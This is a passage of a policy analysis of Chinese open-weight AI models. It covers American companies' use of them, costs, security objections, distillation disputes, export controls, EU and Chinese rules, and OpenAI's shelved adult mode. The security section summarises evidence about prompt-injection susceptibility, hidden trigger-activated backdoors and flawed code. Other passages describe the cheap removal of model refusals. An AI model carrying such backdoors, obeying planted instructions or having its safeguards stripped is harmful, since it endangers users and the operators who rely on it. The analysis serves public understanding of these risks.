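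The chairmen conclude that open release is a deliberate strategy to make the world dependent on Chinese technology. They quote researchers at a state academy who described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". These documents are better evidence of what officials want than of why a particular company publishes a model. Meta published Llama for similar commercial reasons without direction from the US government. State money probably matters most to how long Chinese companies can keep releasing expensive models at a loss. The policy could also change, since the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

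### Use by American companies

The chairmen, Republicans Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published their report on 20 November 2026 after a seven-month investigation. They collected documents and briefings from three companies, which they treat as examples rather than a representative sample. The table summarises what the companies told them, as IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reported.

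| Company | Chinese models | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen | Assistant for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts; summaries of about 250,000 support cases and calls a day |
| DoorDash | 25 model families approved and deployed | Various, each with at least $5,000 in computing and running costs |
| Anysphere | A base model from Moonshot AI | Foundation of Composer 2, the main in-house model in the Cursor coding platform |

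Airbnb's figures are the best evidence of heavy everyday use. They are consistent with chief executive Brian Chesky's statement in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). DoorDash's 25 model families show that its engineers try many Chinese models, but are weaker evidence of how much the business relies on them. Given the $5,000 threshold, their combined cost could have been as low as $125,000, very little for a company of its size.

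Anysphere's case shows why the use of Chinese models is hard to count. Cursor's customers saw a product under the company's own name, and learned that it was built on a Chinese model only after an independent developer identified it. Spending records would not have revealed use by Airbnb or DoorDash, because neither had paid a Chinese developer.

For the wider market, the chairmen cite Chinese models' 41% share of downloads from the leading site for open models over the previous year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Download counts are a poor measure of use, as they are for uncensored models. Shares of tokens, the units of text that models process, are more informative but cover only particular platforms.

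The companies cite performance and cost. DoorDash's research lab said that Kimi K2.6 and Anthropic's Fable 5 had both outperformed the Anthropic models it used before, at a lower cost, according to Quartz (2026). The heads of Coinbase and the start-up Lindy have publicly recommended Chinese models for saving money, according to Slashdot. In their July letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the chairmen acknowledge that the models are capable, cost less and can be customised more.

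The report makes twelve recommendations, and Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists the main ones:

- start an American open-weight AI initiative;
- set a standard for recording where models come from;
- create an "AI bill of materials" that tells buyers which models are inside a product;
- keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure;
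- test Chinese models systematically.

The evidence most directly supports the bill of materials, because it would have shown Cursor's customers what they were buying. It would also be useful for American models, which have their own flaws and licence terms.

None of the three companies immediately answered Smalley's request for comment. In the summer, a DoorDash spokesperson had told reporters that the company looked forward to discussing how it used AI safely, including American frontier models and open-weight ones. Mark Montgomery, of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, supported the chairmen and said that companies would always ignore security for a lower initial cost. In *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), a report by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Chinese industry experts called the inquiry "politically driven" and said that it would raise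 costs for American companies and consumers.

### What a company would save

An example based on Airbnb's traffic shows how much the price difference can matter. Suppose an assistant handles 80,000 exchanges a day, each using 3,000 input tokens (the customer's message, the company's instructions and the booking details) and 500 output tokens. It then processes 240 million input tokens and 40 million output tokens a day. Willison gave the prices for the last three models on 23 October 2026, and K3 is at its launch price.

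| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (open) | $3 | $15 | $1,320 | $481,800 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | $2 | $10 | $880 | $321,200 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (closed) | $2 | $10 | $880 | $321,200 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | $4 | $20 | $1,760 | $642,400 |

K3.1 Pro would cost about $321,000 a year less than Opus 5.5, but no less than GPT-6.1 Sol. Actual bills would differ from these estimates because some models generate more tokens than others for the same job, and providers charge less for recently processed input.

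The best Chinese models have lost much of their price advantage. At launch, DeepSeek's R1 cost $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1. Competition between hosts hasn't lowered the price of Moonshot's K3 much, as most of the seven hosts on OpenRouter initially charged the same as Moonshot.

The larger savings now come from cheaper open models that are good enough for the job. An assistant that answers booking questions doesn't need to be able to design software, so a company can fine-tune a small Qwen model for that task and run it on rented servers. The chairmen's worry about price makes more sense for this kind of work than for the most demanding tasks.

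### Security objections

Critics mainly object that Chinese models may send data to China, behave badly in hidden ways, censor political subjects, or leave American companies dependent on Chinese suppliers. How each objection applies depends on where the model runs.

| Objection | Chinese company's own service | Chinese model hosted in the US | Self-run Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sent to China | Applies fully | Mostly removed | Removed if the user controls network access |
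| Hidden behaviour | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Political censorship | Training and service filters | Training only | Training only, and the user can change it |
| Dependence | Prices, access and future versions | Mainly future versions | Future versions |

A Chinese company that hosts a model receives everything its users type. Chinese law requires such companies to give "technical support and assistance" to the public security authorities on request, according to an April 2026 letter to Airbnb from the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026). This is a serious objection to using DeepSeek's app or Moonshot's paid service for confidential work.

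The risk of data reaching China is a weak objection to what Airbnb does. Weights cannot transmit anything by themselves, and the chairmen accept that user data is much less likely to go directly to China if the model runs on American servers. An AI agent that can browse the web or send messages could still leak data, so its operator has to restrict what the agent can reach. According to IANS, a Chinese military project called for this kind of precaution, with models from four Chinese developers running on a network not connected to the internet.

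**Hidden behaviour.** This objection is harder to answer, because anything a model learned in training remains in the weights wherever it runs. The letter to Airbnb cites research from the security firm CrowdStrike, which asked DeepSeek R1 to write programs. About 19% of them had severe security flaws, rising to about 27% when the prompt said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike didn't conclude that DeepSeek had done this on purpose. The increase may be an unexpected side effect of training the model to follow the Communist Party's positions.

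The letter also cites a CAISI evaluation from September 2025, in which agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those on US frontier models to obey malicious instructions planted in their material. That weakness could help any attacker, and moving the model to an American server does not fix it. Both results concern models from 2025, so they may not hold for K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.3.

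A deliberately planted fault would be harder to detect, since the model could behave normally until it received a trigger that no tester had tried. Fine-tuning might not remove the fault, and products built on the model, such as Composer 2, could inherit it. The best protection is to check the code a model writes and limit what an agent may do. These precautions are sensible with American models too, but a company has more reason to take them if a foreign government might influence the developer.

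**Censorship.** Chinese developers train their models to avoid or distort subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the US models did. On DeepSeek's own service, a filter can delete an answer after the model has started to write it. A US company hosting the model doesn't need to use that filter, but the trained behaviour remains.

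People with the weights can change this behaviour as well. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had fine-tuned to answer questions China censors. Other people remove refusals from American developers' models in much the same way. Censorship rarely matters for a customer-support assistant, but it matters more in education, news and research, particularly if users don't know which model they are using.

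The chairmen compare dependence on Chinese models to small American carriers' dependence on telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The carriers bought the equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen think dependence on models could be worse, because people can rename models, adapt them and build them into other products until nobody knows where they are.

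Replacing models is usually easier than tracing them. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take up to six months, and said it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately. A company that already has the weights can also keep using them after a dispute with the developer. Customers of the developer's own service have less protection. Moonshot AI's *Model Pricing* says the company plans to retire all its K2 models by the end of December 2026, but anyone who downloaded K2 can keep using it. However, having old weights gives no right to future versions, and a company that stops receiving improvements may soon want to switch models.

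The chairmen also warn that attackers will use Chinese models. They say that the tool behind the autumn break-ins at South Korean financial institutions ran on a DeepSeek model, and that researchers cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest model from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6% for about $4,400, as Bot Mutiny reported. These arguments concern whether developers should publish weights at all, because attackers would have the same models even if every American company stopped using them.

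### The distillation dispute

American officials and companies say that Chinese developers owe much of their progress to distilling American models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot and said these focused on skills such as coding and using software tools.

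In September, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA made a wider accusation. They concluded that six leading Chinese developers had run industrial-scale distillation campaigns, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, according to Bot Mutiny. The White House has separately accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, as Constantin reported. Using them would help to explain K3 even if Moonshot had copied nothing.

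Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and its evidence comes from its own logs, which outsiders can't inspect. The agencies agree with its basic claim, which makes that claim more credible.

DeepSeek partly answered the charge in the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, saying it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's output. It acknowledged that the web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1 may have learned from them indirectly. In its launch post, Moonshot explains K3 differently, saying that changes to the model's design, training and data made it about 2.5 times more efficient than K2 at turning computing power into ability. This doesn't rule out distillation, because "data" could include another model's answers.

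A rough calculation suggests that the answers copied from Claude can't have supplied most of Kimi K2's general knowledge. If each of the 3.4 million exchanges contained 5,000 tokens, Moonshot would have collected 17 billion tokens. That is about 0.1% of the 15.5 trillion tokens it used in the first and longest stage of the model's training.

But even a few million good examples could help a great deal later in training, when a developer teaches a model to plan long jobs, use tools and recover from mistakes. They could also save the developer from paying experts to write such examples. American companies reportedly sell Chinese developers about $500 million of training data a year, so some of this help may be legal.

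Distillation through a paid service doesn't reveal a closed model's design or provide the chips and engineering needed to train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. K3 also beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on some benchmarks. Imitation alone would not easily produce that result, although a developer could distill several models and then add its own reinforcement learning. Distillation has therefore probably shortened the Chinese developers' lag and lowered their costs, but only partly explains their competitive position.

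A fair test of how much distillation helps would be to train two versions of a model, one with the copied answers and one without. Moonshot did something similar when it measured how much K3.1 Pro lost by leaving out material on cyberattacks. Only the developers could run the distillation test, and they have little reason to publish the result. Outsiders might learn something by watching whether Chinese progress slows after American companies block more of the accounts used for copying.

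The chairmen also worry that distilled models may lack the original's safeguards, according to MeriTalk. The concern is sound because a developer can copy the original's answers to useful questions and leave out its refusals.

### American open-weight models

R1 visibly affected American developers. Less than two weeks after R1's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. OpenAI released gpt-oss that August. Nvidia, Google and Thinking Machines Lab have since released open models, and in October 2026 Meta released Muse Spark Open, which it calls the most capable American open-weight model.

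These releases have not yet closed the gap with China. The highest-ranked American open-weight model came tenth in the latest independent ranking that the chairmen examined, behind six Chinese ones, according to Bot Mutiny. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) examined whether companies had to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. The chairmen concluded that no American open-weight model yet matched the combination of price, performance and flexibility that Chinese models offered. In September, Congress had advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

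Closed developers have also responded. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 a few days after K3 appeared and regained first place on the Artificial Analysis index, and Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash, a fast model. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* found no public evidence for some commentators' suspicion that American companies had been holding back finished models. OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6.1 Sol as Moonshot does for K3.1 Pro, which also weakens the case for switching.

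A strong American open-weight model would resolve the objections about Chinese influence, and companies like Airbnb could probably adopt it easily. But it would not restore a closed provider's control over content. If ChatGPT or Claude refused a request, the user could take it to an American model instead of a Chinese one, and could remove that model's refusals just as easily.

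## What governments have done about open weights

Governments have so far done more to encourage open-weight models than to restrict them. The United States, the European Union and China all have rules or policies that affect these models, but some of the measures that drew the most attention in 2026 existed only as drafts or in press reports.

| Government | Measure | Status in December 2026 | Effect on open weights |
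|---|---|---|---|
| US | AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Current policy | Encourages publication |
| US | Early government access to new models (June 2026) | Voluntary | Obliges nobody |
| US | Ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models | Reportedly considered in July 2026, not adopted | None |
| US | Licences for chips that Chinese companies use remotely (November 2026) | In force | Could slow future Chinese models |
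| EU | AI Act duties for general-purpose models | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 | Lighter duties for some open models |
| China | Registration before exporting certain technology | In force since 16 October 2026 | Covers some open releases |
| China | Longer list of controlled technology | Draft | Near-automatic licences for open releases |

### The United States

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, published a report on open weights that President Biden had ordered. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions at the time, but advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act. NTIA worried that rival countries would use American open models in military and intelligence work and learn from their design. DeepSeek released R1 six months later, and many officials now have the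 opposite worry, that Americans depend on Chinese weights.

Biden's last rule on the subject, in January 2025, also exempted open models. It would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The law firm King & Spalding noted that it excluded open-weight models and closed models trained using fewer than 10^26 computing operations. Cheung and Wang (2026) write in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that the government rescinded the rule two days before it was due to take effect and had not replaced it.

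The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 made encouraging open models a policy aim. It left developers to choose between open and closed release, but promised to help researchers and start-ups get computing power. The plan said openness had "geostrategic value" because foreign businesses and universities might adopt American models as their standard. When OpenAI released gpt-oss that August, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that America needed the best open models "for innovators to build on and for America to export", as Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported.

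This support was for American models. In July 2026, after Kimi K3 launched, some officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese models in retaliation for the alleged distillation of American ones, according to Tech Policy Press. Reports that officials might bar American companies from using Chinese weights prompted the industry letter of 24 July, and Amodei opposed a ban too. The analyst firm theCUBE Research says the US signed a pact in China that month endorsing open models, while officials were still arguing about a blacklist.

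No ban had followed by early December. In November, *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) was still asking what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The House chairmen's recommendations that month stopped well short of a general ban.

An executive order of June 2026 also called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, though an October article in Lawfare, a legal publication, argued that the result was a licensing system in practice. Open-weight developers can take part, but The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release details, so outsiders can't tell which of them, if any, have agreed.

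Tech Policy Press argues that open models should face the same risk requirements as closed ones, because their ordinary use carries similar foreseeable risks. The argument is stronger because open weights can't be recalled once released, so those 30 days are the developer's last chance to act on what the government finds. However, the framework is of little use for Chinese models. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3 before its weights came out, but neither could have ordered Moonshot to delay the release.

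### What export controls can reach

American export law gives the government much stronger powers over closed models than over open-weight ones. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one living in the US. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic disabled both models worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. The order took effect quickly because Anthropic could switch off access for everyone. Customers got the models back on 1 July.

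Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. They could apply to chips, rented computing power, or model weights before publication.

**Chips.** Few companies make advanced AI chips, and a government can inspect shipments and punish smugglers. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power, which put it two years behind. He also said it took four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. Despite the shortage, the best Chinese models trail the frontier by only months on most tests.

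A Chinese developer can avoid importing chips by renting time on them in another country. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department released a rule to address this practice, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The rule took effect three days later. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, advanced chips now need a licence if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

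The rule could considerably affect future open-weight models. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access entirely. That is a worst case, and licences, smuggling or Chinese chips could shorten the delay. The rule does not affect Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had already published.

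Until a developer releases a finished model, its weights are stored on a limited number of servers. The US can require a licence before an American company sends those weights abroad, as the rescinded rule would have done. It is less certain that the US could stop the company from publishing them. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, and a developer could argue that it also protects weights. The US has no comparable control over a Chinese company's weights on servers in China.

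**Published weights.** US export regulations generally do not cover technology and software that are already public. Chinese legal scholars quoted by Cheung and Wang conclude that uploading weights to Hugging Face counts as publication, and that American regulators would struggle to stop the weights from spreading. Congress could change the law, but enforcement would still be difficult. Just Security points out that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who wanted the weights, which would end open access. Any approved user could also pass on a copy.

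Blacklisting a developer doesn't stop American companies from using its open-weight models. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Zhipu, now called Z.ai, on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies can send to a foreign business. The list doesn't prohibit them from downloading what that business publishes, so Hugging Face was able to use a Z.ai model after the July 2026 break-in.

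### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It requires their developers to:

- keep technical documentation for regulators;
- give information to companies that build products on the model;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data.

Developers of qualifying open models are exempt from the first two duties. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets people use, change and share it freely, and must publish its weights and information about its design and use. Developers don't have to publish the training data, so a model can qualify without meeting the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

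A model can lose the exemption because of its licence. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines rule out licences that limit a model to research, set a threshold for the number of users, or require a separate agreement for certain commercial uses. Apache 2.0 and MIT should pass. Kimi K3's licence almost certainly fails, because it requires large hosting companies to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Charging for access to a model can also disqualify it.

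A model also loses the exemption if it poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for possible large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes this risk when training used more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can designate less computing-intensive models too. A common estimate of training computation is:

operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters. If Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, as it did Kimi K2, the training took about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. About 16 trillion tokens would reach the threshold. Reinforcement learning adds more computation, so K3 is probably above it.

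Developers of systemic-risk models must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Protection against theft does little for an open-weight model once it is released, since anyone can download it. Developers will also struggle to learn of incidents involving copies that other people run. Testing is the most useful duty for open models, provided the developer does it before release.

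Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, demand changes and restrict or withdraw them from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to developers with turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with €20 million in turnover could be fined up to three-quarters of its turnover.

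The Act gives developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. The later deadline applies to DeepSeek R1 and the original Kimi K2, but not to gpt-oss, which OpenAI released three days after the cut-off.

These powers work best against companies that do business in Europe. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw an open-weight model, but people who have downloaded it will keep their copies. A Chinese developer with no European assets may also ignore a fine, though it could lose European customers by doing so.

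The Act has even less effect on people who remove a model's refusals. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who alters a model normally takes on the developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training computation. Removing refusals for a few hundred or a few thousand dollars uses far less computation than that, although other laws still apply to what a person does with the altered model.

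### China

On 17 July 2026, the day after Kimi K3's launch, Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech urging countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, concluded that China's lead in open models had become explicit state policy. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks this reading leaves out half the speech. Xi's next point was about security and "controllability", and he closed by calling for better safeguards against loss of control. In Webster's view, the government wanted both openness and control but had not decided how to balance them.

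Other evidence supports Webster. Earlier in July, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS. Cheung and Wang add that officials raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence.

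Chinese legal scholars have proposed several systems in between. At a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers. Developers would only have to file a notice for basic open models, while frontier models would face a security assessment and export controls. Technology central to national security would generally stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to ban the release of any weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find security flaws. Taken literally, the rule on security flaws could cover almost any good coding model.

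On 16 October, China's Commerce and Science ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export they would ban or restrict, 23 of which concern AI. *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (DIGITIMES, 2026) identifies the draft's main targets as leading foundation models and advanced agents. A ministry spokesperson told Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, that how the rules would apply depends on how a model reaches foreign users.

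| How the technology goes abroad | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app or website | No export licence needed |
| As a lightweight version on a user's device | No export licence needed |
| As an open release | Near-automatic licence |
| As a restricted model on a Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Near-automatic licence available |
| As a restricted model in other local deployments abroad | Ordinary export licence |
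| After it is already public | Outside the controls |

The draft treats hosted access as less sensitive than handing over the technology. The US government did the opposite in June by restricting foreigners' access to Anthropic's hosted models but not to published weights.

Since 16 October, exporters have had to register listed technologies before sending them abroad, and they must continue to do so until the final list takes effect, according to ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, ChinaTechNews reported in *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, so the draft had not stopped major releases. The public consultation closed on 15 November, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports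 amid US rivalry* (2026). The ministries had not published a final list by early December.

In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), Thorbecke thinks Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the supply of open models, but isn't doing so now. This seems right, because even a licence that is granted almost automatically can be refused, and officials who learn of a release in advance have a chance to intervene.

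The draft's ban on exporting some kinds of technology could matter more. It would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding security flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). It would also prohibit exports of the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Under Chinese law, companies can apply to export restricted technology but can't export prohibited technology. A general model like GLM-5.3 can write both malicious code and ordinary programs. If officials treated such a model as prohibited technology, the easier licensing for open releases would not help its developer.

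Webster doubts that Chinese officials fear dissidents will use open models to organise, since the state already monitors the internet closely and the best models need expensive hardware. Webster sees cyberattacks on China, or a demonstration that a model can help make a biological weapon, as more plausible reasons for Beijing to tighten restrictions. Even then, the government might first require developers to filter training data or strengthen models' refusals before banning releases. Officials may also feel they have time, because American developers will probably encounter new dangers first.

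A senior engineer at Z.ai gave Cheung and Wang another reason why officials are calm. The engineer said that few people have enough computing power to use the largest models against China on a serious scale, and that the US, which has enough, already has better models. This argument is more convincing for a 2.8-trillion-parameter model than for a smaller one that a criminal group could run, and it does not account for attackers who rent access from a host.

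Even without an order from Beijing, Chinese companies could stop publishing their models' weights. Alibaba kept the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 closed earlier in 2026, and Webster thinks this was probably for commercial reasons. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed.

### How a ban on a published model would operate

If the US government decided to ban Kimi K3.1 Pro, export law would be a poor fit because the model comes from abroad and is already public. The Commerce Department also has powers over technology from foreign adversaries. In 2024 it used them to bar Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, from selling its software or providing updates in the US, but it did not penalise people who kept using the software.

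The Kaspersky ban worked partly because antivirus software is of little use without updates. Downloaded model weights keep working without updates, so to ban an open-weight model the government would also have to act against American hosts and users.

| Who | What the US could order | How well it would work |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Stop serving American customers | Could cut off paid access, but not existing copies |
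| Hugging Face | Remove the files | Works on that site only |
| American hosting companies | Stop running the model | Works well, since their services are public |
| Large American businesses | Stop using the model and confirm this in writing | Most would comply, but checking is difficult |
| Companies with products built on the model | Replace it or disclose it | Depends on identifying the model |
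| People running it privately | Stop using or sharing it | Very hard to detect |
| Foreign hosts and download sites | Little directly | Mostly out of reach |

Kimi K3's files total 1.56 terabytes and take about three and a half hours to download on a one-gigabit connection. Unless the government acted before publication, people around the world would have copies before Hugging Face received an order to remove the model.

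The ban would also have to define which models it covers. If it covered only Moonshot's exact files, it would be easy to avoid, because even slight fine-tuning creates a different file. Extending it to every descendant would include products like Cursor's Composer 2, and could also include versions that Americans had altered to remove Chinese censorship, such as Perplexity's R1 1776. If the ban extended to models distilled from Kimi, investigators might have no reliable way to prove where a model came from.

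Companies could challenge the ban in court. The Commerce Department's power relies on an emergency-powers law that exempts "informational materials", and companies could argue that the exemption covers weights. They could also raise the free-speech argument from the source-code cases.

Even a successful ban would mostly affect people who obey the law, which is partly why Amodei objects to one. So it would reduce American dependence on Chinese developers more than it would reduce misuse. A narrower rule for government contractors would be easier to enforce, because agencies can write it into contracts and inspect the work.

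The ban would also do little to strengthen closed providers' content rules, because American open-weight models would remain available. Removing that alternative would require rules that cover open-weight models from any country.

Beijing is much better placed to stop a Chinese model because it can order the developer not to publish it. Webster is confident that the government has this ability and infers that officials did not consider the release of Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. The US similarly has more influence over an unpublished model from Meta or Nvidia than over one already online. The two countries have good reason to agree on testing before release, since each has the most control over its own developers.

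### Countries that rely on open weights

Restrictions in either country would also affect governments that use open weights to depend less on foreign companies, an aim often called AI sovereignty. Holding the weights gives a government the same control that companies want and lets it adapt the model to local languages.

Many government-backed AI projects build on existing open-weight models. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 such AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the US and China. Fifty of them are developing language models, and 40 of those disclose their method. Of these 40, 19 build on an existing open-weight model, 17 start from scratch and four do both, so 23 depend at least partly on someone else's weights. Singapore, for example, built a recent national model on Alibaba's Qwen.

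Anthropic's shutdown in June gave these governments a new reason to worry about closed American models. Foreign customers lost access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for 19 days because of an order from Washington that had nothing to do with their own conduct. Executives feared the order would undermine American efforts to sell AI abroad, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) also listed erratic export controls among the obstacles to those efforts.

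China has presented its open models as an alternative. In July, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, which promises to help developing countries gain access to AI. But free weights can bring other kinds of dependence. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares the strategy to Huawei's in telecoms, with Chinese companies giving away the model and selling the technology around it. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, warns that uncritical use of Chinese models would replace one dependency with another.

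Some Chinese writers say openly that influence is part of the appeal of open models. Zhang Huibin, a law professor quoted by Cheung and Wang, argues that countries that adopt China's open models will "naturally accept" its technical standards and rules. This may be too optimistic, because weights can run on Nvidia chips and in a local data centre, and a country can switch to another open model more easily than it can replace a telephone network.

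CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes Beijing's October draft as a possible shift away from China's long-standing support for open models. The draft leaves out technology that is already public, so a government that built on Qwen could keep its model but might not get the next version. That would matter little for a translation service but much more for cyber defence, where attackers may soon have better models.

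Countries can reduce this risk by keeping their own copies of several models and testing whether their systems work with more than one. They can also save their fine-tuning data and apply it to a different base model later. Training a national model from scratch gives more independence, but costs far more and may produce a weaker model. The 17 projects that took this route may still need foreign chips, over which Washington has much more control than over published weights.

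## Adult modes at closed providers

An adult whose request ChatGPT refuses can take it to an open-weight model, and no government has prevented this. Sexual writing is a useful case for judging what refusals achieve, because it is legal for adults in most countries and many people want it. OpenAI also promised to allow it, then changed its plans.

### OpenAI's promise and retreat

OpenAI loosened its written rules in February 2025, eight months before it announced an adult mode. Its Model Spec had previously ruled out sexual content in general, but the revised version classed only sexual content involving minors as "prohibited" (Wilkins, *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut*). *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that written erotica became acceptable in appropriate contexts. ChatGPT still refused much of it, and users kept asking for more freedom.

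On 14 October 2025, Sam Altman wrote on X that ChatGPT would offer "erotica for verified adults" from December. When critics objected, he replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). He also said erotica was just one example of the company giving adults more freedom.

OpenAI missed the December date. That month, Fidji Simo, its head of applications, told reporters that adult mode would arrive in the first quarter of 2026, because the company first wanted to get better at predicting users' ages, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT plans to launch adult mode in early 2026*. Age prediction began on 20 January. In early March OpenAI postponed adult mode again, saying that improvements to ChatGPT's intelligence and personality mattered to more users. Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing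 back the launch of its 'adult mode'* reported that the company still intended to release the feature.

On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had put adult mode on hold indefinitely. According to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026), OpenAI confirmed this to the newspaper and said it wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that some people inside the company had discussed scrapping the project. OpenAI has not announced that it has done so.

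The adult mode Altman promised still had no launch date in September, when Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that ChatGPT still applied its existing limits to requests for erotic content. OpenAI's help pages still did not mention an adult mode in late November. They describe a setting called *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT*, which makes the chatbot more cautious about sexual and romantic role-play, among other subjects. The setting is on by default for teenagers, and OpenAI turns it off when an account moves to the adult version, so adults get a somewhat less restricted ChatGPT.

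### Why OpenAI stopped

OpenAI briefed its wellbeing advisory council in January 2026, and the members unanimously opposed adult mode. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says they feared that erotica would make some users emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to access it. One member pointed to people who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, and warned that OpenAI could create a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council that it planned to go ahead.

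Some employees shared these worries. They also expected compulsive use and a drift towards more extreme material, and thought chats might replace real relationships. Altman's post had surprised many of them. Others asked what an erotic chatbot had to do with OpenAI's mission of developing AI that benefits humanity.

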